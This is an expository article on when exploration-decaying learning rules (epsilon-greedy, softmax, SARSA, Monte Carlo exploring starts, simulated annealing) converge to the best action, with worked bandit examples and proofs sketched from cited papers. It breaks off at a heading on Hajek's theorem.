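# Learners that explore less over time: when they converge on the best action, and how drifting, manipulated or self-dependent rewards break the guarantee

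## What is a decaying-exploration learner, and what counts as convergence?

A decaying-exploration learner is a rule for choosing repeatedly among the same options without knowing beforehand how much reward each one gives. The rule estimates each option's reward and updates the estimates as it goes. It usually picks the option with the highest estimate, sometimes picks one at random, and makes these random picks less often over time. Statisticians arrived at such rules through work on the design of experiments, such as medical trials in which a doctor must choose the next patient's treatment while evidence on both treatments is still coming in. Computer scientists adopted the rules for reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards, and economists use them to model how people adapt in markets and games.

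According to several theorems, a learner of this kind ends up with the best option under certain conditions on how fast its random picks may fade and where its rewards come from. "Ends up with" has at least four meanings that are easy to confuse.

### A learner that never explores

The simplest setting is the two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". It has two actions, called arms, and each gives a random reward. Suppose the reward is always 1 or 0, and the probability of getting 1 is 0.7 for arm A and 0.4 for arm B. The learner is not given these probabilities and observes only the reward from the arm it pulls. A greedy learner tries each arm once, then always pulls the arm with the higher average reward so far.

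With probability 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 per cent, A's first pull returns 0 and B's first pull returns 1. The learner now pulls B, whose average can fall but never reach 0, because its total already includes a 1. A's average stays at 0, because only another pull of A could change it. The learner therefore never returns to A, the better arm, and loses 0.3 per round on average. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) cite a two-armed case of this kind as the classic argument for exploration. In a similar example in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the greedy learner gets stuck with probability 1/4.

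The learner can stay stuck on B even without the floor at zero. If payoffs varied more freely, a run of bad luck on B could pull its average below A's and free the learner, but that may never happen. The proof in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) combines two events: the early samples of the other arms are misleading, and the average of the inferior "decoy" arm stays close to its true value in every later round. The events are independent because they concern different arms, so the probability that both happen is the product of two positive numbers and is therefore positive. Banihashem and colleagues also report earlier results in which the greedy learner fails with substantial probability even after many initial samples of each arm.

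Their own paper concerns a series of self-interested agents, such as shoppers on a marketplace or users of an AI system. Each agent makes a few decisions in a row, sees everything its predecessors saw, and explores only as far as doing so helps it within its own few rounds. Each choice carries a small cost, and an agent may skip a round. For any fixed number of rounds per agent, the group still gives up on the better arm with positive probability. To prevent this, somebody has to keep exploration going after it stops looking worthwhile to the current agent.

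Greedy choice does not always fail. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) covers problems with a great many arms, where a greedy learner does some exploration without being designed to, because it can abandon several good arms after misleadingly poor results and still have another good one left. Greedy choice also does well in some problems where the circumstances of each choice vary enough to push the learner towards different arms. With only two arms and unchanging circumstances, a greedy learner gets neither kind of exploration.

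### States, policies and Q-values

A bandit offers the same choice every time, but a farmer who plants wheat this year changes the soil for next year's crop. The usual model for problems like the farmer's is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states (soil conditions), a set of actions (crops), and, for each state and action, a random reward and a probability of moving to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. A policy gives the probabilities with which the learner picks each action in each state. A bandit is a Markov decision process with a single state.

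An action can bring rewards several steps later, so the learner needs a way to value a sequence of rewards. Theorists use a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, and multiply a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^*t*. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35 per cent of its full value.

A Q-value, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the learner's estimate of the long-run reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. The correct value for a learner that acts optimally afterwards is

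$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_b Q^*(s',b)\big],$$

where *R*(*s*, *a*) is the average immediate reward and *s'* is the random next state. The value of an action is thus its average reward now plus the discounted value of the best action available next. In a bandit the second term is the same for every arm, so the learner need only estimate average payoffs.

It can do so in two ways, both of the form

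$$Q \leftarrow Q + \text{step} \times (\text{reward} - Q).$$

If the step for the *n*th reward is 1/*n*, then *Q* is the average of all rewards so far, with each weighted equally. If the step is a constant α, the weight of an old reward shrinks by a factor of 1 − α each time a new one arrives. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 a hundred times in a row and then 0 twenty times. The sample average is still 0.83, while an estimate with α = 0.1 has dropped to about 0.12. The constant-step estimate adapts faster but stays noisy. If the reward distribution never changes, the sample average approaches the true mean, while the constant-step estimate keeps fluctuating around it (for arm A above, with α = 0.1, by a standard deviation of about 0.1).

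### Exploration schedules

The best-known way to explore is epsilon-greedy, in which the learner picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value. The random pick can also land on the greedy action, so with two arms and ε = 0.1 the learner takes the arm with the higher estimate 95 per cent of the time. Softmax (or Boltzmann) exploration chooses action *a* with probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*a*)/τ), where *Q*(*a*) is the action's estimated value and τ is a "temperature". A high temperature makes the choice nearly uniform, and a temperature close to zero makes it nearly greedy. At τ = 0.1, softmax also takes the arm with the higher estimate about 95 per cent of the time if the estimates are 0.7 and 0.4. If they were 0.7 and 0.69, softmax would choose almost evenly, while epsilon-greedy would stay at 95 per cent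 because it depends only on which estimate is higher.

An exploration schedule is the rule that sets ε, or the temperature, at each time. Under persistent exploration, the rate stays above some fixed positive level. Under decaying exploration, it tends to zero, as with ε = *c*/*n* on the *n*th visit to a state, for some *c* between 0 and 1. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) describe the trade-off in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*. With decaying exploration, the learner's actions can eventually become optimal, but it adapts more and more slowly. With persistent exploration, it can keep adapting indefinitely, but its actions never become optimal in the ordinary sense because a fixed share of them remains random.

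Exploration becomes very rare as visits accumulate. With ε = 1/(2*n*), the learner makes an average of about 0.35 random picks between the millionth and the two-millionth visit. If a neglected arm improved during that stretch, the learner would most likely not notice by the end of it.

To adapt, a learner must also update its estimates in response to what it finds by exploring. Singh and colleagues' convergence theorem for one class of persistent explorers requires step sizes that shrink to zero. They call this "somewhat self-contradictory" because in the limit the learner still explores but can no longer learn from what it discovers.

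### Four meanings of "it converges"

In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) ask what people mean when they call a learner converged. In mathematics, a sequence of random numbers converges with probability one if, with that probability, it eventually comes within any chosen distance of its limit and stays there. A learner produces many sequences, so calling it converged is ambiguous unless we specify which sequence we mean.

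Convergence can refer to the learner's estimates, as it does in the classical result for Q-learning. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the next action will be the best available one, whatever the learner actually does. Its Q-values approach *Q*\* provided that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. A learner that always chose uniformly at random would meet this condition, so its estimates would converge to the correct values, but its behaviour would never improve.

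Value estimates can also be correct for a learner that never explores again but wrong for one that still does. Singh and colleagues give a three-state problem in which, at one state, two actions are worth 75.8 and 74.9 if the learner never explores afterwards. If half of all actions are exploratory, the values fall to 58.6 and 58.8, making the second action better. The order reverses because the first action leads towards a state where a random mistake loses a lot of reward.

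Or the policy may settle: the probabilities with which the learner acts approach fixed values. A weaker claim is that action frequencies settle, meaning the share of all rounds so far in which the learner has taken each action. Neither implies good choices. Abel and colleagues propose that a learner's behaviour has converged when the smallest number of internal states that could reproduce its future behaviour can fall no further. The greedy learner locked onto arm B passes this test easily, since a machine with one state, always pulling B, would do everything it will ever do. (Their learners have finitely many internal states, like any program on a real computer. It follows that such a learner has only finitely many exploration rates available and cannot lower its rate for ever without reaching zero. A schedule like *c*/*n* is an idealisation.)

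The remaining sense concerns results. Regret is the reward lost against the best single action in hindsight, holding the observed reward sequence fixed:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t).$$

Here *r*~t~(*a*) is the reward action *a* would have given in round *t*, and *a*~t~ is the action the learner took. When rewards are random with fixed averages, researchers often replace the actual draws with the averages and call the result pseudo-regret. Average regret, which is regret divided by *T*, tends to zero if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The stuck greedy learner loses about 3,000 in 10,000 rounds and 30,000 in 100,000, so its regret is linear. Banihashem and colleagues report that the best achievable regret for bandits with fixed distributions is proportional to log *T* divided by the gap between the arms on a particular problem,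 and roughly proportional to the square root of *T* in the worst case over all problems. Dynamic regret instead compares the learner with the best action in each separate round, and policy regret accounts for how the environment would have reacted to a different course of action.

The bandit with arms A (0.7) and B (0.4) is enough to show how the four claims differ. All the learners below use sample averages, and the entries describe their long-run behavior.

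| Learner | Both estimates correct? | Policy settles? | Share of rounds on A | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, first pulls A = 0, B = 1 | No, A stays at 0 | Yes, on B | 0% | 0.3 |
| Greedy, first pulls A = 1, B = 0 | No, B stays at 0 | Yes, on A | 100% | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 for ever | Yes | Yes, at 95/5 | 95% | 0.015 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 1/(2*n*) | Yes | Yes, on A | 100% | 0 |
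| Greedy, but tries the arms in turn at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, … | Yes | No | 100% | 0 |

The second learner behaves perfectly, but only by luck, because it has a false belief about B that it will never correct. The last learner never settles on a policy, because it pulls B with certainty at every second scheduled trial, however much it has learned. But only 20 of the first million rounds are scheduled trials, so their effect on the frequencies and the average regret vanishes. Anyone who reads "the learner converges" in a theorem therefore needs to check which column the theorem is about, since the third learner, for example, would count as converged in a paper about estimates and as a failure in a paper about regret.

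### What the theorems assume about rewards

The classical theorems require technical conditions, such as a finite number of states and actions and rewards of finite variance, but their assumptions about where the rewards come from matter more. In the model of Singh and colleagues, the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the action taken, with probabilities that never change. Many everyday situations don't meet this condition.

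Rewards must be fixed over time, meaning that the same action in the same state has the same distribution of rewards in the thousandth round as in the first. A commuter who has settled on the quicker of two roads to work is no longer guaranteed to have the best route once the council opens a new bridge on the other.

Rewards must also be reported truthfully. Papers in this tradition seldom state this assumption because their update rules use the reward itself, not someone's report of it. But if a head office sends money to the branches with the best sales figures, and the branch managers write those figures, the managers could misreport them to get more money.

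The rewards must not depend on the learner's history, except through the state. A painkiller works less well after a month of nightly use than on the first night, so its reward depends on how often the patient has already taken it. Adding the missing history to the state (here, the patient's tolerance) can sometimes restore the assumption, but only if the learner can observe it and the number of states stays manageable.

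The rewards also must not depend on the learner's policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it would take each action, except through the action it takes. A lender who judges character well breaks this condition because she sets the terms of a loan by how likely the borrower is to repay. The borrower's disposition therefore affects what he receives before he repays or defaults.

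## Why does such a learner find the best action when rewards stay fixed?

If rewards are fixed and truthful and depend only on the state and the action, a learner that explores less over time finds the best action when its exploration schedule meets two conditions. Singh and colleagues call this combination GLIE, short for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". Infinite exploration means that the learner takes each action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often. Greedy in the limit means that the probability of taking any non-greedy action tends to zero. A learner that never explores violates the first condition, and epsilon-greedy with ε fixed at 0.1 violates the second. The schedule ε = *c*/*t*, where *t* is the round number, barely meets both.

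### The proof for two arms

In the earlier bandit example, arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4. The learner pulls each arm once and then follows epsilon-greedy with ε = 1/*t*, where *t* counts the rounds after those two pulls.

The proof starts by showing that the random picks never run out. In round *t* the learner picks A at random with probability 1/(2*t*), which is half of ε. The probability that it makes no such pick between rounds *n* and *N* is the product of the factors 1 − 1/(2*t*), and because 1 − *x* never exceeds *e*^−*x*^,

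$$\prod_{t=n}^{N}\Big(1-\frac{1}{2t}\Big)\;\le\;\exp\Big(-\frac12\sum_{t=n}^{N}\frac1t\Big).$$

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the right-hand side goes to zero as *N* increases, however large *n* is. So with probability one, there is always another random pick of A to come, and A is therefore picked at random infinitely many times. The same goes for B. This is one half of the Borel–Cantelli lemma: independent events whose probabilities add up to infinity happen infinitely often. The other half is that events whose probabilities have a finite sum happen only finitely often, whether or not they are independent.

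Random picks of A do become very rare. On average, the learner makes about 7.2 of them in the first million rounds and 10.7 in the first billion. The round number must grow a hundredfold for there to be a 90 per cent chance of at least one more.

The lemma's guarantee fails if exploration fades a little faster. With ε = 1/*t*², the expected number of random picks for each arm over an infinite run is only 1/2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/12 ≈ 0.82, and a given arm has a 0.36 probability of never getting one. The last section described an unlucky start, with probability 12 per cent, in which A's first pull pays 0 and B's pays 1. In 36 per cent of those runs the learner would never pull A again, so at least 4 per cent of all runs would end on the wrong arm. Among schedules of the form 1/*t*^*p*^, each arm is certain to get infinitely many random picks only if *p* ≤ 1.

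Once the learner is sure to pull each arm infinitely often, the average reward from each arm approaches its true mean by the law of large numbers. This holds even though the learner decides when to pull an arm based partly on earlier rewards. Imagine each arm's rewards as a stack of cards shuffled in advance. The learner decides when to turn over the next card but can't change what is printed on it, so the average over the whole stack is still the true mean. This is the step that relies on fixed rewards.

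From some round onwards, both averages stay within less than 0.15 of the true means. Those means are 0.3 apart, so A's average stays higher. The learner then picks A whenever it acts greedily, and pulls B only when a random pick lands on it, which has probability 1/(2*t*). Its estimates converge to the true means, its policy settles on A, and its average regret tends to zero.

### How much the learner loses before it settles

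The proof does not show when the estimates fall into the right order, and with ε = 1/*t* this can happen very late. After the unlucky start, the probability that the learner has still not gone back to A by round *N* is about 0.56/√*N*. This probability shrinks slowly, and the learner loses 0.3 per round until it returns to A. Over *T* rounds, the expected loss from the unlucky start is at least 0.04√*T*, or about 1,280 in the first billion rounds. Random picks of B lose only about 3 over the same period, so the learner explores far too little, even though it converges.

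A larger constant in the schedule cures this. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, study the schedule

$$\varepsilon_t = \min\Big\{1,\ \frac{cK}{d^2 t}\Big\},$$

where *K* is the number of arms, *c* is a constant above 5 or so, and *d* is a number no larger than the gap between the best arm and the second best. They prove that the probability of pulling a given inferior arm in round *t* is then at most about *c*/(*d*²*t*). Since the sum of 1/*t* grows like a logarithm, so does the regret, and Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that regret must grow at least that fast.

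The proof counts mistakes from random picks and greedy picks separately. The schedule fixes the number of random picks. A greedy pick can be wrong only if some arm's average is off by at least half the gap. By round *t*, each arm has had a number of random pulls proportional to ln *t*, and the probability that its average is that far off falls exponentially in the number of pulls. An exponential of a logarithm is a power, so the probability of a greedy mistake falls like 1/*t* raised to some power, which exceeds one if *c* is large enough. The expected total of greedy mistakes is then finite, so random picks account for nearly all mistakes in the long run.

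The rule's weakness is that setting *d* requires knowing in advance how far apart the arms are. For arms A and B the right value is 0.3, and with *c* = 5 the learner chooses at random for the first 111 rounds, after which ε = 111/*t*. Its random picks lose it about 280 in reward over a billion rounds. If a cautious designer who didn't know the gap chose *d* = 0.01, the learner would choose at random for the first 100,000 rounds and lose 15,000 in that time. If the designer chose 0.3 and the real gap were 0.01, the theorem would no longer apply.

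Auer and colleagues also ran the schedule on seven bandits with two or ten arms, for 100,000 rounds each. With the best constant *c* for each problem, it almost always did better than the other rules they tried. The main exceptions were two of the ten-armed problems, which they attributed to the schedule exploring all arms equally, however bad some of them look. No single value of *c* worked reasonably well on all seven problems, and performance fell off rapidly when *c* was wrong. They also prove a logarithmic bound for a different rule, UCB1, which doesn't require knowing the gap. UCB1 adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, which is larger the less often the learner has pulled that arm, and then picks the arm with the highest total.

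The problem persists in practice. Che, McInerney and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* that exploration rates from theory often contain unknown gaps or unspecified constants, so companies whose recommendation systems show random items to a fraction of users tend to set the rate ad hoc.

### Why softmax is harder to tune

With epsilon-greedy, the designer sets the rate of random picks directly. With softmax, the rate also depends on how far apart the estimates are. Write η for the inverse temperature 1/τ, so that a higher η makes the learner greedier, and let η = *b* ln *t*. Suppose the learner knows both means exactly. It then pulls the worse of two arms with probability 1/(1 + *t*^*b*Δ^), where Δ is the gap between the means. For regret to stay logarithmic, *b*Δ must be at least 1. With *b* = 2 and a gap of 0.1, the learner would lose about 7,300 in reward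 over the first million rounds, even though it already knew which arm was better. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) concludes that η must rise at least at the rate (ln *t*)/Δ.

They then show that a learner that raises η this fast from the first round may never recover from a bad start. In their example, the worse arm always gives a reward of 1/2, while the better arm gives 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ and otherwise 0. If the better arm's first pull gives 0, the estimates are 0 and 1/2, and the learner returns to the better arm with probability 1/(1 + *e*^η/2^), which is below *t*^−*b*/2^. When *b* is greater than 2, these probabilities have a finite sum, so by Borel–Cantelli the learner may never return. With *b* = 4 and Δ = 0.1, the bad first pull has probability 0.4, and 27 per cent of the runs that begin with it never try the better arm again.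 About 11 per cent of all runs therefore lose 0.1 per round for ever.

No value of *b* avoids both problems in this example. The gap is below 1/2, so a learner needs *b* > 2 to avoid exploring too much, but those are exactly the values at which it can lock in.

The paper concludes that every monotone schedule is suboptimal, which slightly overstates what it proves. Its first repair keeps η at 1 for a number of rounds proportional to (ln *T*)/Δ², then jumps to ln(*t*Δ²)/Δ. This schedule never decreases, so it is monotone too. It works because it starts with a long stretch of nearly random choice, but the designer has to know both the gap Δ and the total number of rounds *T* to set the length of that stretch. Without that knowledge the dilemma returns, because the rewards can be misleading throughout any fixed initial stretch.

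Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues attribute the problem to softmax treating an average of one reward the same as an average of a thousand. Softmax is equivalent to adding independent random noise from the Gumbel distribution to each arm's estimate and choosing the arm with the highest total. Their better fix divides the noise for each arm by the square root of the number of times the learner has pulled it. A rarely pulled arm keeps getting large random boosts, while the estimate of an often-pulled arm hardly changes. Regret then grows at most like *K*(ln *T*)²/Δ, and the designer doesn't need to know the gap or *T*. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) gets a similar result with a cruder method that leaves softmax unchanged and adds periods of purely random choice that get longer over time.

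None of this contradicts GLIE, which concerns only where the learner ends up. Singh and colleagues give a softmax schedule that satisfies both conditions by adjusting itself to the estimates:

$$\eta = \frac{\ln n}{C},$$

where *n* counts the visits to the current state and *C* is the current difference between the highest and the lowest estimate there. (A logarithm also governs the cooling of simulated annealing, the subject of the next section.) With two actions, the one with the lower estimate gets probability 1/(*n* + 1) whether the estimates are far apart or close together, so the schedule behaves much like epsilon-greedy. Its regret is sublinear, but Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues point out that on some problems it grows almost as fast as *T* itself.

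### From arms to states

When actions also lead to new states, the law of large numbers alone no longer guarantees that the learner finds the best action. The reward that follows an action depends on how well the learner acts afterwards, which changes as it learns, so the learner is averaging a changing quantity even though the environment is fixed.

Singh and colleagues deal with this for SARSA, a learning rule whose name lists what each update uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. After taking action *a* in state *s*, receiving reward *r* and choosing *a'* in the next state *s'*, the learner sets

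$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

Q-learning replaces *Q*(*s'*, *a'*) with the highest estimate available in *s'*, max~b~ *Q*(*s'*, *b*). SARSA instead learns the value of what the learner actually does next, including mistakes it makes while exploring. SARSA is therefore called on-policy, and Q-learning off-policy.

Their theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions and rewards of finite variance. If the learner follows a GLIE schedule and three further conditions hold, then with probability one its Q-values approach the correct values *Q*\* and its policy approaches an optimal one.

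- The learner keeps a lookup table with a separate number for every pair of state and action, so that changing one estimate leaves the others alone.
- For each pair, the step sizes α add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. These are the Robbins–Monro conditions, and steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, … satisfy them.
- The states communicate, meaning that the learner can get from any state to any other.

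The step sizes must add up to infinity, or the learner cannot fully correct a wrong initial guess. With steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the initial error would remain forever. The squares of the step sizes must have a finite sum so that random noise in the rewards averages out, which it never does with constant steps.

The proof tracks the largest error in the table. Suppose first that the learner used the Q-learning update, that no entry was off by more than 10, and that γ = 0.9. The highest estimate in the next state is then off by at most 10. Discounting multiplies this error by 0.9, so the average target each entry moves towards is off by at most 9. Once the learner has updated every entry often enough, the whole table is within about 9 of the truth. The average targets are then within about 8.1, and the errors keep shrinking towards zero in this way. Mathematicians call an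 operation that shrinks distances by a fixed factor a contraction.

SARSA's target differs from that of Q-learning by an extra term,

$$\gamma\,\big[\,Q(s',a') - \max_b Q(s',b)\,\big],$$

which is zero when the next action is greedy and negative when it is not. The average size of this term is at most γ times the probability of a non-greedy action times the largest difference between estimates. With a 1 per cent chance of a non-greedy action and estimates up to 20 apart, it comes to at most 0.18. Under GLIE the probability tends to zero and the estimates stay bounded, so the extra term vanishes and the contraction wins. To show that the estimates stay bounded, Singh and colleagues compare them with two Q-learning processes that update the same entries in the same order. One uses the maximum over next actions and stays above SARSA's estimates, and the other uses the minimum and stays below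 them.

If exploration continued at 1 per cent for ever, the extra term would remain and the argument would only bound the error at about 0.18/(1 − 0.9) = 1.8. The estimates would still settle, but on values that include the effect of the continuing mistakes. Singh and colleagues prove that, for epsilon-greedy and other persistent explorers that choose actions by rank, the resulting policy is the best one available to a learner that must keep making random picks at that rate.

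### Counting visits instead of rounds

The Borel–Cantelli step needs more care with states than with arms. Whether the learner takes an action on its next visit to a state can depend on its estimates, which depend on its earlier actions, so the events are not independent. Singh and colleagues use an extended version of the lemma in which each probability is conditional on the history so far. If those conditional probabilities sum to infinity, the learner still takes the action infinitely often.

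The learner must also keep returning to every state. Suppose it visited only some of the states infinitely often. Because the states communicate, some action in one of them leads to a state outside this group with positive probability. The learner takes that action infinitely often, so it leaves the group infinitely often. Since there are only finitely many states outside, it must visit at least one of them infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption. The argument fails if the learner can enter a state that it cannot leave, which a later section covers.

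Their epsilon-greedy schedule is therefore ε = *c*/*n*(*s*), where *n*(*s*) counts visits to state *s* and *c* lies between 0 and 1. A schedule of *c*/*t*, where *t* is the round number, could fail. If the learner visited a state only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, ε would be *c*/*k*² on the *k*th visit, and the learner would eventually stop picking actions at random there.

Step sizes can go wrong in the same way. *Robbins-Monro conditions for persistent exploration learning strategies* (Rokhlin, 2018) gives a condition for learners that base the step size on the number of visits to the state. The products of step size and exploration probability must add up to infinity. Take a state with two actions, a step of 1/*n* on the *n*th visit, and ε = 1/*n*. The product for the neglected action is 1/(2*n*²), and the sum is again about 0.82. The learner would try this action infinitely often but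 never fully correct its estimate, because the steps are tiny by the time it tries the action. The remedy is to count separately for each pair of state and action, so that the tenth try of a rare action gets a step of 1/10 no matter how late it comes.

Q-learning's estimates converge under weaker conditions than SARSA's. Its target has no extra term that must vanish, so infinite exploration and suitable step sizes are enough. With a GLIE schedule, the learner also becomes greedy with respect to these estimates, so it ends up acting optimally.

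### How long it takes with states

A guarantee of convergence with probability one doesn't limit how long convergence takes. For a long time, bounds on that time either applied to Q-learning with a fixed rule for choosing actions or relied on strong assumptions about every policy the learner might use. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (Nanda and Chen, 2025) assumes only that some policy exists under which the learner can get from every state to every other. The learner chooses uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise by softmax with temperature τ, using its current estimates.

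The bound on the average squared error has two parts. One comes from the initial guess and shrinks by a constant factor with every step. The other comes from noise and is roughly proportional to the constant step size α. With a suitable α, the number of steps needed for an error of ξ grows like 1/ξ², apart from logarithmic factors, so ten times the accuracy takes about a hundred times as many steps. Q-learning that chooses actions by a fixed rule has the same dependence on ξ.

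Exploring less also slows the progress that the bound guarantees. The initial error shrinks at a rate proportional to (ε/*m*)^*r*^, where *m* is the number of actions and *r* is roughly the number of moves it may take to get from one state to another. If a state ten moves away can be reached only through ten exploratory actions in a row, halving ε slows the guaranteed progress by a factor of about a thousand. This is an upper bound on the error, and a learner may do better, but it explains why an exploration schedule that is adequate for a bandit can be far too slow for a large maze.

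Nanda and Chen also bound how far the learner's actual policy falls short of the optimum. The bound is the error in the estimates plus a term that grows with ε and τ. Lowering both makes the learner act better on what it knows but slows its learning. Most of their analysis still holds when ε and τ change over time.

The theorem doesn't cover plain epsilon-greedy, which corresponds to τ = 0. The proof relies on the policy changing smoothly with the estimates, but an epsilon-greedy learner switches abruptly when two estimates swap order. Part of the bound also contains 1/τ², so the bound becomes useless as τ approaches zero. Nanda and Chen know of no finite-time analysis of epsilon-greedy in this setting, although it is the version most people use.

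### When exploration never stops and the learner still fails

Endless exploration and shrinking step sizes may not be enough for every sensible way of averaging rewards. The long-standing test case is a method called Monte Carlo Exploring Starts. Each episode begins with a random state-action pair, and every pair always has at least some fixed positive probability of being chosen. From the next step on, the learner acts greedily until the episode ends, then uses the total discounted reward to update its estimates. The initial-visit version updates only the pair that opened the episode. The first-visit version updates every pair that occurred, using the reward collected from that pair's first occurrence onwards.

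In their textbook, Sutton and Barto call the convergence of this method one of the most fundamental open questions in reinforcement learning. Tsitsiklis (2002), in *On the Convergence of Optimistic Policy Iteration*, proved that it converges in the special case where the starting pairs are uniformly random and the step sizes are the same for all pairs. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis had earlier found an example where the initial-visit version fails to converge, but only because the episodes heavily favoured actions that currently looked bad.

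Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026), in *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough*, give an example in which learning usually fails even though the greedy action starts episodes at least as often as the alternative. In each of three states arranged in a ring, the learner can "move" to the next state for a reward of 1 or "stay" for a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and every action ends the episode with probability 0.1. Moving is best and is worth about 5.3. One episode in ten starts with a uniformly random state-action pair, and the others follow a rule that depends on which actions currently have the highest estimates. From the initial estimates they chose, 99.6 per cent of simulated runs ended with the estimates for both actions tied at about 1.6 in every state, and the other 0.4 per cent found the optimum.

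This happens because the learner uses sample averages, so the step size for each state-action pair is one divided by its number of updates. While the learner cycles through bad policies, "move" gets more updates than "stay", so its steps become smaller. If noise then brings the learner to the optimal policy, "move" has the higher estimate in every state, but both estimates are far below their true values (about 5.3 and 4.3), so updates tend to raise them. The estimate for "stay" rises in larger steps and overtakes the one for "move", and the learner leaves the optimal policy. As the steps shrink, the learner ends up staying close to the point where the two estimates are equal.

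Monte Carlo targets lack the contraction that SARSA's convergence relies on. SARSA's targets approach those of Q-learning, which use the table's estimate for the best next action, and an error in the table can shift such a target only by a smaller amount. A Monte Carlo target is the reward from following the current policy throughout, which can jump when two nearly equal estimates swap order.

For the first-visit version, the evidence is strong but is not a proof. Oliviers and Vinnicombe use a ring of 13 states and show that, with the noise averaged out, the learner spirals through 26 suboptimal policies towards a tie. They then simulated 40,000 noisy runs of a billion steps each, starting them as if the learner had already made several thousand updates per pair. Fewer runs escaped when they started with more updates. By their fitted formula, about 19 per cent escaped when the count for "stay"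 began at 3,000, and about 0.01 per cent when it began at 12,000. They continued a sample of the trapped runs to a trillion steps, and none escaped. Because they carefully designed the rule for starting episodes themselves, these figures are little guide to how often the trap would occur in ordinary use.

They do prove that the initial-visit version can be repaired by dividing a common step size by the probability that the current policy would choose the opening action in that state. If episodes starting in some state open with "move" 95 per cent of the time and "stay" 5 per cent, an update to "stay" is 19 times as large but comes one-nineteenth as often, so both estimates move towards their targets at the same average rate. Sample averages also give rare actions larger steps, but they base the step size on how often the learner tried an action in the past, which can be badly out of date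 after the policy has changed.

When rates are equal within each state and the noise is averaged out, every change of policy is an improvement. Noise can undo an improvement, but the learner always has at least some fixed probability of reaching a better policy and staying long enough to move on from it. Since there are finitely many policies, it eventually settles on the best. The theorem also requires random tie-breaking and step sizes that satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions without dropping too suddenly.

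Earlier repairs made the updates uniform over all pairs of states and actions, which requires knowing how likely each state is as a starting point. The new repair needs only the probabilities of the actions within a state. Oliviers and Vinnicombe note that in chess this means tracking tens of legal moves instead of about 10^45^ positions. Their theorem does not extend to the first-visit version. They suspect from initial experiments that the method converges whenever updates to the greedy action are on average at least as large as those to any other action in the same state, but they have not proved it.

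## How slowly must simulated annealing cool?

Simulated annealing is a method for finding the best of a very large number of options, such as the shortest tour of a hundred cities. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi, and independently Černý, proposed it in the 1980s by analogy with a solid that reaches a low-energy arrangement if it is melted and then cooled slowly. Unlike a bandit learner, which can pull any arm at any time, annealing can only move from its current option to a neighbouring one, such as the same tour with two cities swapped, so it may have to pass through several bad options to reach the best.

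1. Pick a neighbour of the current option at random.
2. If the neighbour costs the same or less, move there.
3. If it costs *d* more, move there with probability exp(−*d*/*T*), and otherwise stay.
4. Lower the temperature *T* a little.

The cooling schedule, which sets *T* at each step, is the method's exploration schedule. As with softmax, a lower temperature means less exploration.

### A landscape with one trap

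Suppose a machine has a dial with five settings, and each setting has a known running cost.

```
cost
 4 |              *
 3 |        *
 2 |                    *
 1 |  *
 0 |                          *
      1     2     3     4     5   setting
```

The process proposes each adjacent setting with probability 1/2. At either end of the dial, half of the proposals fall outside the range, and the process stays where it is. Setting 5 is the global minimum, with the lowest objective value of any setting. Setting 1 is only a local minimum. No neighbour has a lower objective value, so a method that accepted only improvements would never leave it.

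The depth of a local minimum is how far the process must climb above it, by the easiest route, to reach a global minimum. To get from setting 1, where the objective is 1, to setting 5, the process must pass through setting 3, where the objective is 4, so the depth of setting 1 is 4 − 1 = 3.

At a low temperature, the chance of escape per step is the product of four factors. The process proposes setting 2 with probability 1/2 and accepts it with probability exp(−2/*T*). From setting 2, it goes on to 3 rather than back to 1 with probability about exp(−1/*T*). From 3, it goes down the far side with probability 1/2. The product is about ¼ exp(−3/*T*), and its exponent contains the depth, 3, because the two climbs of 2 and 1 add up to it.

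If the temperature never changed, the process would face a dilemma.

| Fixed temperature | Long-run share of steps at setting 5 | Average number of steps from setting 1 to setting 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 116 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 1,770 |
| 0.3 | 96% | 90,000 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 4 × 10^13^ |

At a low temperature, the process almost always stays at the best setting once it has found it, but it takes far too long to get there. Robini (2012) notes in *Theoretically Grounded Acceleration Techniques for Simulated Annealing* that a well-chosen fixed temperature can sometimes compete with cooling, but that there is no general way to choose it. Cooling starts the process at the high temperature at the top of the table and moves it down to lower ones.

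### Hajek's theorem

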